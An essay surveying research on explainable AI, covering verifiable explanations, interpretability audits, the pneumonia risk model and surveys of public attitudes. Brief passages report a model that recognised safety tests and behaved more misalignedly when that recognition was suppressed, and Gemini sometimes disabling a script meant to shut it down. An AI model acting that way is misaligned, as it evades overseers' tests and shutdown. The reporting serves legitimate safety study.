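*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only if it lets the person check the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says whether a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may mean trying every dead end, but checking one takes only as long as following the line. If the line goes through a wall, the person knows that the AI has made a mistake and can try to solve the maze without it. Checking the path can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out.

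Most explanations in the research literature don't help people check the answer, as the path drawn through the maze does. Highlighted words show what influenced the model, but people still have to decide for themselves whether the answer is right. On this view, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters, because a path through the maze is just as useful if the AI found it in some other way.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In 24 it did not. In 21 of those, people with AI help failed to outperform whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In the other three they succeeded, but would have done so without explanations too. In all five results where people could check the answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Those five tasks were mazes, trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two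 sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

The pattern is striking, but the sorting required judgement, and Fok and Weld did it after the results were public. They also applied a high standard. They count the hotel heatmap as a failure because people who used it did worse than the model alone, even though it raised their accuracy by ten percentage points.

Guo and colleagues object that the theory covers only explanations that directly reveal the answer. An explanation can also be useful when combined with something else a person knows. For example, a radiologist might give a score less weight because the heatmap is centred on an old surgical scar. I think this shows that checking is the most dependable way an explanation can help, but not the only way.

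In medicine, doctors can rarely check an AI model's answer on the spot. Fok and Weld list medical tasks among those where the usual explanations don't let people check the answer. For example, a heatmap of a mammogram can't confirm that a woman has cancer, so doctors need to examine tissue from a biopsy.

### What participants knew and what they could do

Some of the weak results may reflect flaws in the experiments more than in the explanations. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. For example, a participant who takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry has made a mistake only if the umbrella was a bad bet given the forecast and the scoring. If researchers don't explain the scoring, participants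 will guess at different goals, and their answers won't really be comparable.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants a well-defined problem in even one condition. This weakens many claims that people use explanations badly. Poorly defined problems also make a small benefit from explanations harder to detect, because confusion about the goal adds noise to participants' scores.

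Bansal and colleagues paid people five cents for each correct answer about a review, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Copying the AI would have scored 84% and earned no bonus, so people had some reason to risk overruling it even when agreeing was more likely to be right. Every group had the same incentive, so the comparison between them is still fair, but people who only wanted to be right might have used the explanations differently.

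Experiments like these also allow only a few responses. Participants in the hotel study could answer "genuine" or "deceptive", but could not ask a colleague or request more information. Interviews by Mansi and colleagues, which averaged 72 minutes, suggest how much this leaves out. They asked doctors to imagine choosing a drug dose with the help of an AI system, and teachers to imagine placing students in computer science courses. Each looked at a mock screen and described what they would do.

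Mansi and colleagues compiled a list of 60 actions from the answers and linked them to 12 kinds of information. Doctors said they would message other doctors or call a pharmacist, and teachers said they would talk to a colleague or to a child's caregiver. An experiment that counts only the final choice between two answers would leave out a useful phone call that an explanation led to. But the list is based on what 14 people said they would do in an imagined situation, and busy doctors may make fewer calls than they expect to. The list is a good guide to what future experiments should measure, but it doesn't show that explanations lead to better treatment or better course placements.

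### From people who can act to people who cannot

The experiments measured whether explanations led to better choices, a benefit that people with only one option could not have received. Explanations might still help those people understand their situation or feel better about it, but a count of correct answers does not measure either effect. So even if explanations do little for people who can act, it does not follow that they do even less for people who can't.

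A common argument for giving explanations to everyone is that they greatly improve the decisions of doctors and loan officers, and so benefit even patients and applicants who never read one. The evidence so far gives this argument only modest support, at least for heatmaps and highlighted words. The evidence is stronger for explanations that let a professional check the answer.

The random heatmap result is also a warning for people who have no decision to make. Participants in the hotel experiment saw 20 reviews, and those in the beer experiment saw 50 and learned after each one whether they had been right. Even with that practice, people often accepted bad advice when it came with a reason. The woman in the screening programme gets one score and one explanation, and may wait years to find out whether the score was right, so she has almost no chance of learning to tell a good explanation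 from an empty one.

An empty explanation can't worsen a woman's choices while she has none to make, but she may remember it when she does. If she concludes from a heatmap that her high score was due only to dense tissue, she could take a new lump less seriously two years later, when she can decide whether to see a doctor.

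## Explanations that help users by informing someone else

The screened woman could also benefit from an explanation she never sees. Suppose a developer learns from an explanation that the scoring model responds to a label printed on the image, and retrains the model to ignore it. Every woman whose mammogram the new version scores may be better off, even if she has no decision to make.

### From an explanation to a better model

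This indirect route takes several steps, and the first is for someone to get an explanation that reveals something new about the model. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, but the companies with the most powerful models often keep these private. An outside auditor or a hospital may therefore be unable to take this first step.

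Whoever gets the explanation then has to recognise a fault in it. A doctor can tell that a rule about asthma looks wrong, but most doctors would not understand a finding that two layers of a network interact. An engineer who understands that finding may not know what it implies for patients. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents had trouble explaining their results to end users.

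The person who recognises the fault also needs the authority to act on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a domain expert may want to impose a safety rule on a model but have no right to retrain it. Similarly, a radiologist who distrusts a heatmap cannot change the model herself and needs the developer to listen to her.

Finally, the repair has to work. Knowing which feature causes bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that adjusting the feature will correct the behaviour. Orgad and colleagues cite tests in which rewording the prompt or further training often changed a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. A developer who withdraws the model instead helps users only if the replacement is better.

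A failure at any step removes the whole benefit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a screening model has a hidden flaw, which would lead to bad advice for 50 women a year. An audit has a 50% chance of revealing the flaw if it exists, the developer has a 60% chance of acting on the finding, and the repair has an 80% chance of working. The audit then spares an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 50 = 2.4 women a year from bad advice, whether or not they see the explanation. If nobody has the authority to act, it spares none, however good the explanation is. False alarms would also reduce the benefit, since a developer might make a sound model worse.

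The route is also slow. If a woman's odd heatmap prompts an investigation, she will probably have had or missed her scan long before the new version is ready.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided they were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a weight that people can read.

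The warning came from another model in the comparison, which learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home when they needed intensive care.

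Nobody had explained the neural networks themselves. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based model had learned the asthma pattern from the data, the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining the networks without information about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

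So the researchers saw the explanation and acted on it, and future patients with asthma stood to gain without needing to know that the rule existed. Other patients may have been worse off as a result. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so logistic regression put about nine more such pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. On another dataset, the difference was only about two pairs in every hundred. The networks never reached a clinical trial, so it is unclear whether patients as a whole did better without them.

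Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate risk scores for each fact about a patient and for some pairs of facts. Doctors can view each score as a graph and redraw any that seem wrong. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

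The original researchers had not noticed either of these patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern, but the rule-based model had no rule about it. An explanation can reveal one fault and leave others hidden. The logistic regression may have contained the same patterns, since it learned from the same patients, and anyone on the project could have read its weights.

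A dissenting view of the case from bioethics is that the model made no mistake, because it correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. A hospital could use such predictions to find groups who need more than the usual care, and asthma patients would rightly rank low on that list. Using the predictions to decide whom to send home would be a mistake, because every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment, so the data can't support that decision for any group. On this view, the remedy is to work out which decisions the data can support, test the model on those decisions, and use it only for those. Being able to read the model may even do harm by tempting people to treat an association as a cause.

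Caruana (2022) accepts part of this in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. His slides describe the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The patterns for chest pain and lung disease also support the dissenters by suggesting that correcting the score for asthma alone would have left similar errors.

But ordinary testing might not have exposed the problem. If the model had been tested on more records from the same hospitals, the asthma pattern would have made it look more accurate, as Caruana's slides point out. A clinical trial could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after doctors had sent some asthma patients home. Thinking carefully about where the data came from was safer than either, and the readable rule prompted the researchers to do it.

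### Auditing a model through its features

Any doctor could read the asthma rule, but someone who audits a modern neural network with an SAE has to rely on features that a person or another model has labelled. Guo and colleagues measured how much such features help with the audit task mentioned earlier, telling whether a language model was trained on toxic comments.

One experiment used two models, one trained on toxic comments from a public dataset and the other on non-toxic comments from the same dataset. In each test, one of the two models, chosen at random, continued a piece of text, and a judge had to decide which model had written the continuation. In some conditions the judge had only the text and the continuation. In others it also had descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features.

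| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

With five features, the judge gave four more correct answers per hundred. An ideal reasoner could have got nearly all the available information from three, so the judge left much of it unused.

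Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, both to describe the features and to make the judgements, so the results are weak evidence about human auditors. Some of the gain may also have come from the wording of the prompts, because only the prompt with features assigned the judge the role of a model security analyst.

A real auditor would also look at more than one continuation. If each judgement were right 54% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 1,001 texts would be right about 99% of the time, so even a small gain per text could matter. But the errors might not be independent, because one badly labelled feature could mislead the judge on many texts. And an auditor who read a thousand continuations might well recognise, without any explanation, that a model had been trained on toxic comments.

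*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes a harder version of this task, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. The team counts discovering hidden goals among the things sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are good for. But finding a goal planted for an exercise doesn't require anyone to repair or withdraw a model that people use.

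Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 came closer to doing so. The company's usual tests had found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model could recognise them as tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind described the benefit as a more accurate test. Whether users gained depended on what Anthropic did with the result.

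### What interpretability research is for

Researchers disagree about how much of their work should aim at practical results like these. Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research by how actionable its findings are outside the field, based on how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. They also want comparisons with simpler methods, because a tool that beats only other interpretability tools may not be worth using. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

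They also describe what each audience for this research needs:

| Audience | Example of an action | What the audience needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Select training data, remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, ways to modify behaviour |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in a particular application | Explanations of the model's errors |
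| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning, improve how they work | Explanations in the terms of their field |
| End users | Trust or override an output, change what they do | A broad rationale in plain language, controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

Everyone in the table except the end users could help the screened woman without showing her anything.

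The team at Google DeepMind has changed its work in a similar way. It used to aim at reverse-engineering neural networks completely. Now it starts from a problem that bears on the safety of future AI systems and measures progress with a "proxy task", a test on today's models with objective results. The team regrets spending much of 2024 on making SAEs reconstruct a network's activity more accurately without knowing how useful a given improvement was. It learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not.

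The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They confirmed their explanation and learned how to prevent the problem without looking inside the network.

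Moshkovitz and colleagues think the trouble starts earlier, when researchers invent methods before deciding what an explanation is for. They used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 11% included a study with users. In the survey, 26 of 34 respondents had found explanations at least moderately helpful, but 15 had not known how to check an explanation's quality. People who like explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals from their criticism if its main aim is scientific understanding.

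*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends that kind of research with a story about Galileo. In 1609 Galileo showed the Venetian senators that his telescope could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. He had no such practical reason to point it at the sky, where he discovered moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar chance to study what thinking is. A reader objected that Galileo was not looking at the sky idly, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the essay to say more about those questions.

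The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Orgad and colleagues call curiosity-driven research "vital" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a summary of their argument. The Google DeepMind team encourages researchers to follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then either find a practical test of what they have learned or move on.

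People still disagree about whether anyone can tell early which ideas will prove useful. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader called Richard doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader replies that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. In a later blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and measurable results, they neglect understanding in favor of the results.

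Neither side can easily prove its case from history, because people remember the curious scientists who found something more than those who didn't, and a two-week limit would end some slow discoveries before anyone knew their value. A woman who has a mammogram this year can benefit only from research that reaches her clinic soon, but women screened in thirty years may benefit more from a discovery whose use nobody could have foreseen.

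### Whether users need to see anything

None of these goals requires showing an explanation to someone who has no decision to make. The Google DeepMind team needs explanations only for researchers. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation meant for its recipients is valuable only if they can understand it and act on it, which would exclude most explanations of the screened woman's score.

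Bau thinks the most important purpose of interpretability is to help people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable, and he recommends Lisa Schut's work on teaching people what AI systems have learned. Orgad and colleagues describe one example, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But people can learn such things without an explanation of any decision about themselves.

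The indirect route sometimes depends on showing explanations to users, because they may know something that nobody else does. Suppose a model refuses a tenant because of an eviction that happened to someone else with the same name. A developer could study the network's internals for months without finding the error, because the model responded to the record as intended, whereas the tenant would spot it at once. It may be too late for her to get the flat, but if she reports the error and the developer improves how the system matches names to records, later applicants will benefit. She therefore does have a decision to make, which is whether to report the error.

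Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend building explanations into systems that let people flag problems in this way. This works only if someone reads the reports and can act on them, and if the explanation mentions something the user can check. For example, a tenant can check a claim that a landlord once evicted her, but few women could tell whether a bright patch on a heatmap of their own mammogram was a mistake.

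## How much people want explanations they cannot use

People often want to know things that can't affect anything they do, and some will pay to find out. Others avoid information that could help them. If these wishes count towards a person's welfare, an explanation can be good or bad for a patient who has no decision to make. When researchers ask about AI, most people say that explanations matter, but many would give them up for a more accurate model, especially in medicine.

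### Paying to know sooner

In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would pay for information they could not use. Their 80 participants played a long series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. The result was already fixed, but players had to wait 18 seconds to see it. During the wait, five cards turned over one at a time, and players could choose which of two sets to watch. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. In the other, the colours meant nothing. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which came out of the prize if the player won.

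The 40 people in the first experiment chose the informative cards in 44% of rounds across the four prices, and gave up 2.9% of the money they could have won. Someone who cared only about money would never have paid for these cards, which at the highest price cut a player's average winnings from 10 cents a round to 7.5. The participants showed no clear sign of losing interest as the experiment went on. Another 40 people behaved much the same way in a second experiment, and were slightly keener on the cards when the cards turned over faster.

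Bennett and colleagues think the players disliked being uncertain. They compared a model of a player who cares only about money with one that adds a number for how much each person dislikes waiting in uncertainty. The second model was a better fit for 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment.

The sums were tiny, and watching cards that mean something may be less boring than watching cards that don't. Boredom is less likely to explain the results of *When knowledge hurts* (2023), in which people could learn the outcome of a coin-flip lottery early if they accepted pain. They accepted even a high level of pain in nearly half of the trials.

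Medical tests involve higher stakes. *Willingness-to-pay for predictive tests with no immediate treatment implications* (2012) asked 1,463 Americans to imagine a laboratory test that would predict whether they would develop Alzheimer's disease, arthritis, breast cancer or prostate cancer. Between 70% and 88% were inclined to take the test, depending on the scenario. The median amount they would pay ranged from $109 for an imperfect arthritis test to $263 for a perfect prostate cancer test.

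The survey shows that people value tests that don't lead to treatment, although nobody in it had to pay any money. Some of that value may also come from other decisions, since someone who expects to develop Alzheimer's disease can retire early or move closer to family.

### Preferring not to know

*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) notes that people often decline free medical tests that would help them decide about treatment, even when they only have to tick a box while giving a blood sample.

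The best-known example is Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that usually appears in middle age and is eventually fatal. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a genetic test can show whether a healthy adult carries the mutation. For most of that time, doctors had no treatment that could slow the disease. In several surveys before the test existed, more than half of the people at risk said they would take one. In most countries with good records, fewer than a quarter have done so. The result could help them decide whether to have children or how much to save, so people who decline the test may be giving up useful information as well as certainty.

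Golman and colleagues have a theory that covers both people who pay to know and people who refuse to know. It starts from the "information gap", a question that someone is aware of but can't answer with certainty. People may want the answer because it would help them choose, because the question has caught their attention and they are curious, or because they want good news to dwell on. But news makes people think more about its subject, so they may avoid an answer they expect to be bad. For example, an employee who expects a poor evaluation from her manager may leave it unread, unless she can't stop wondering what it says.

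Five experiments with 2,361 people supported parts of the theory. Participants could find out the answer to a riddle or their test score, neither of which would help them decide anything. They were more curious when the question seemed more important and when it had come up more recently. They were also more eager to see their test scores when they expected good news.

### Adding curiosity and dread to the calculation

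Information had no value for a patient with one option in the earlier calculations because her score depended only on her action and her health. We can add her feelings about knowing. A simple formula, which borrows from both Bennett and Golman, is

$$V = \Delta + k\,(q_0 - q_1) - b\,p\,(w_1 - w_0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the value of the information for her decisions, as before. Her uncertainty is $q_0$ before the information and, on average, $q_1$ after it, and $k$ is how much she dislikes uncertainty. In the last term, $p$ is her chance of being ill, $b$ is how much it hurts to think about being ill, and $w_0$ and $w_1$ are how much she thinks about it before and after the information. On average, the information leaves her estimate of $p$ unchanged, so it increases her expected dread only by making her think about illness more.

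Suppose a patient has a 0.3 chance of disease and takes the sharp test from the biopsy example, but can do nothing about the result. If we measure uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, the test reduces it from 0.21 to an average of 0.15. Suppose also that $b$ is 1 and that either result raises her attention to the disease from 0.2 to 0.3. If $k$ is 1, the test is worth 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03 to her. If $k$ is 0.25, it is worth 0.015 − 0.03 = −0.015, and she is better off without it. But if she already thinks about the disease so much that the result can't raise her attention, the second term is zero and the test is worth 0.015 at the same $k$.

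The numbers are invented, but they show how information that neither of two people can act on can help one and harm the other. The effect depends on their temperaments and on what they are already thinking about, which clinic staff rarely know.

Most of this evidence also concerns people's desire to know whether something good or bad will happen, not why an AI model produced its output. The woman whose mammogram got a high score may badly want to know whether she has cancer, but she is much more likely to find out from the MRI than from a heatmap. A heatmap closes an information gap only if she has wondered which part of the image raised her score, and even then an unfaithful explanation could satisfy her curiosity as well as a faithful one, as long as she believed it.

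### What people say about explainable AI

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) asked 2,475 people in seven studies how much they cared about explanations. The first study defined "explainable" to mean that an AI's decision could be put in non-technical terms, so that it was "possible to know and to understand how an AI arrives at its decision". It then asked how important this was for an AI "even if it performs accurately".

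In that study, 170 Americans rated 20 uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. In samples that matched the national population by age, race and gender, the average rating was 3.70 in the United States and 3.68 in the United Kingdom.

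Another study varied the circumstances of a single use, such as deciding who gets a vaccine. Ratings were 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high than when they were low, and 0.49 points higher when the resource was scarce. Nussberger and colleagues suggest that people want explanations of who gets scarce resources so they can tell whether the process was fair.

There is some evidence that people value explanations for reasons besides protection against mistakes. When Nussberger and colleagues described models with accuracies from 60% to 90%, people's ratings of how much explanations mattered fell only slightly as accuracy rose, and stayed above 3.7 even at 90%. If people wanted explanations only for that protection, the ratings should have fallen much more.

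In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, both groups (112 and 1,344 people) leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem most important. But in the larger study, these differences were extremely small.

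The slider somewhat favored accuracy, because a completely accurate AI is useful even if nobody understands it, while one that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone explains it. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that describing accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

"Explainable" also doesn't specify who gets the explanation, which is a more basic problem for our question. Someone who gave parole reviews a 5 may have wanted prisoners to know why a board had refused them, or may have wanted a judge to be able to check the system, which would not require showing prisoners anything.

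### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries whose members spent five days on the subject, rather than the seconds people spend on a survey question. The juries, each of 18 people, met in Manchester and Coventry in early 2019, heard experts argue for each side, and voted on four imagined uses of AI. Two were medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. The third was shortlisting job applicants. The fourth, as described by the Jefferson Center, which helped design the juries, was deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer them a rehabilitation programme.

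For each use, jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The table shows how many of 36 jurors chose each system and how many thought it very or fairly important for the individual to receive an explanation.

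| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Most of the reasons jurors gave for wanting an explanation depend on someone acting on it. A rejected applicant could find out what to improve before applying again, and an offender could work on whatever had counted against him. Some jurors thought an explanation might help a stroke patient avoid another stroke. Others thought it could help people correct a biased system, or help an inquiry after something had gone wrong.

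A few of the jurors' reasons for wanting explanations would apply even if nobody could act on them. One juror wrote that patients have a right to know how the system reached its result. Another wanted the decision to be clear to the offender and the victim. Jurors also valued the conversation an explanation could start between an offender and the police. They expected doctors to tell kidney patients about a decision and answer their questions, but most thought doctors could do this well enough with a system that gave no explanations.

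The votes fit the idea that people mainly want explanations they can use. Job applicants can apply elsewhere and offenders can change their behaviour, but someone having a stroke has almost nothing to decide. One juror, citing the evidence they had heard, wrote that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors made the diagnosis.

But the scenarios differed in other ways. Jurors worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice, and some doubted that any system could predict who would reoffend. The medical witnesses included a kidney patient who was waiting for a donor and had an obvious interest in accuracy, while the witnesses for the other scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff.

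The kidney scenario also encouraged jurors to imagine good news. One juror compared a match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won, "not which order the balls come up". A patient the system passed over might be much more curious about how it works, and is a better example of someone with no decision to make than the patient who gets the kidney.

### Surveys since the juries

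A newer experiment found the same difference between medicine and other fields without using witnesses. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose an AI system for an organisation to use. The options were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, or 95% accurate and not transparent. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were almost twice as high for diagnosing eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and about 1.7 times as high as for criminal justice.

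Overall, though, almost exactly as many people chose the most transparent system as the most accurate. This may be because the transparent system was still right three times out of four, unlike the useless AI at one end of Nussberger's slider. Participants were also choosing for an organisation that would run the system, and an organisation can do more with an explanation than a patient can.

In *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) showed 3,030 people in Germany randomly varied descriptions of hospital AI. For diagnosis, support was about 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale if the AI made fewer wrong decisions than doctors than if it made more. Compared with AI whose decisions doctors could trace and that someone monitored constantly, support was 0.86 points lower if the AI was "not traceable for doctors and is not monitored", and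 only 0.18 points lower if it was partly traceable and occasionally monitored.

People cared about both, but the second result isn't evidence that patients want explanations for themselves. The descriptions did not include telling patients how the AI worked, and they combined tracing with monitoring, so respondents may have cared mainly that someone was checking. Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish survey of about 1,000 people in which the most important feature of a hospital's AI was that doctors remained responsible for decisions. Explainability came second, and accuracy was not in the top three. The order of preference depends on how researchers ask the question.

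For *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 people who used the Merlin app to identify birds in photographs. They were generally curious about how the app worked, but only those who knew a lot about AI or were especially interested in birds would have looked for the details. They mainly wanted explanations to help them judge when to trust the app, take better photographs and learn to identify birds themselves. All of them could act on an explanation, so the study provides little evidence about people who cannot, such as a refused tenant. But it does suggest that mild curiosity is common and that few people will go to much trouble to satisfy it.

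### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from one

Such answers shouldn't be taken at face value, because most people who said in the Huntington's surveys that they would take a test later didn't. Someone who rates explanations as very important may likewise never open the one that comes with her mammogram result. The lottery experiments are better evidence because people gave up real money, but they were buying news about a prize rather than an explanation.

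Sincerely wanting an explanation doesn't always mean a person will benefit from it. A woman may ask for one expecting reassurance, then lie awake because of it. Any relief may also be brief if, as Golman and colleagues assume, news stops being surprising as people get used to it. If she wants the real reason for her score, an unfaithful explanation doesn't give her what she wanted, even if it leaves her satisfied.

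How much weight her wish deserves depends partly on how much accuracy the hospital would give up to grant it. If an accurate model already comes with a reasonably faithful explanation, curiosity alone may be reason enough to offer it. But if the hospital has to use a less accurate model, every patient faces a higher risk of misdiagnosis, including those who never wanted an explanation. The fully transparent system in Hunsicker's experiment would make 20 more errors per hundred diagnoses than the most accurate one, and few patients are likely to be curious enough to accept that.

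van der Veer and colleagues point out that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is nothing to trade. Where they aren't, they suggest running a simple model alongside the complex one and showing users both results. This would avoid the loss of accuracy if doctors still followed the complex model, but the patient would get an explanation of a model that hadn't determined her care, and it could be misleading whenever the two disagreed.

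Some people want to know and others would rather not, so a clinic will probably do better to offer an explanation on request than to include one in every letter. But even an offer can affect people who decline it. A woman who had never wondered why her score was high may start wondering when she reads that the clinic can tell her.

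## What explanations change in people who have no decision to make

If the woman accepts the clinic's offer and reads the explanation, it may change what she knows or how she feels about the system that scored her. Researchers have measured several of these changes, usually in volunteers who imagined a situation or judged a decision about a made-up person. These volunteers had little at stake, so their reactions are only a rough guide to those of a real patient or refused tenant.

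### Actual understanding

People can learn from a good explanation, at least over several examples. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing their state pensions. The best age depends on lifespan, marital status and the size of the pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. One group saw only the answers. A second also read a useful explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should start later to get larger monthly payments. A third also read a placebic explanation, which told them only what they could already infer from the answer, such as that starting at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run".

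Everyone then did ten new cases without help. The average error was 2.5 years for people who had read useful explanations, 2.9 years for those who had read none and 3.1 years for those who had read placebic ones. The useful explanations were clearly better than the placebic ones. Their advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant for errors, but it was for the bonuses people earned for accuracy.

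The content of the explanations mattered, but seeing ten of them improved people's answers by only about four months compared with seeing none. The researchers also wrote these explanations by hand to match the calculator that produced the answers.

People seem to learn little from software-generated explanations. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the borrower's risk of default. Coloured shading, calculated from Shapley values, showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants then tried to predict the model's outputs for other borrowers. The 107 online participants got an average of 2.66 out of eight questions right, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Another 40 people, whom a researcher supervised by video, spent more than twice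 as long exploring the explanations and averaged 2.85. Some of this small gain over guessing may have come from seeing the model's estimates rather than the explanations.

An interactive format may help people understand explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which 199 people tried to understand a university admissions algorithm. Those with an interactive display understood it better than those with a static one. A letter from a clinic is static, but the clinic could put an interactive version online.

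### The feeling of understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments, in which people rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. By the end, they rated their understanding lower. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

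One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*. Chromik and colleagues suggest that people make a similar mistake with AI when they know what information a model uses and assume they also know how the model combines it.

They tested for the illusion by asking participants at several points to rate their understanding of the loan model from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

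| When participants rated their understanding | Online group | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | 4.33 | Not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
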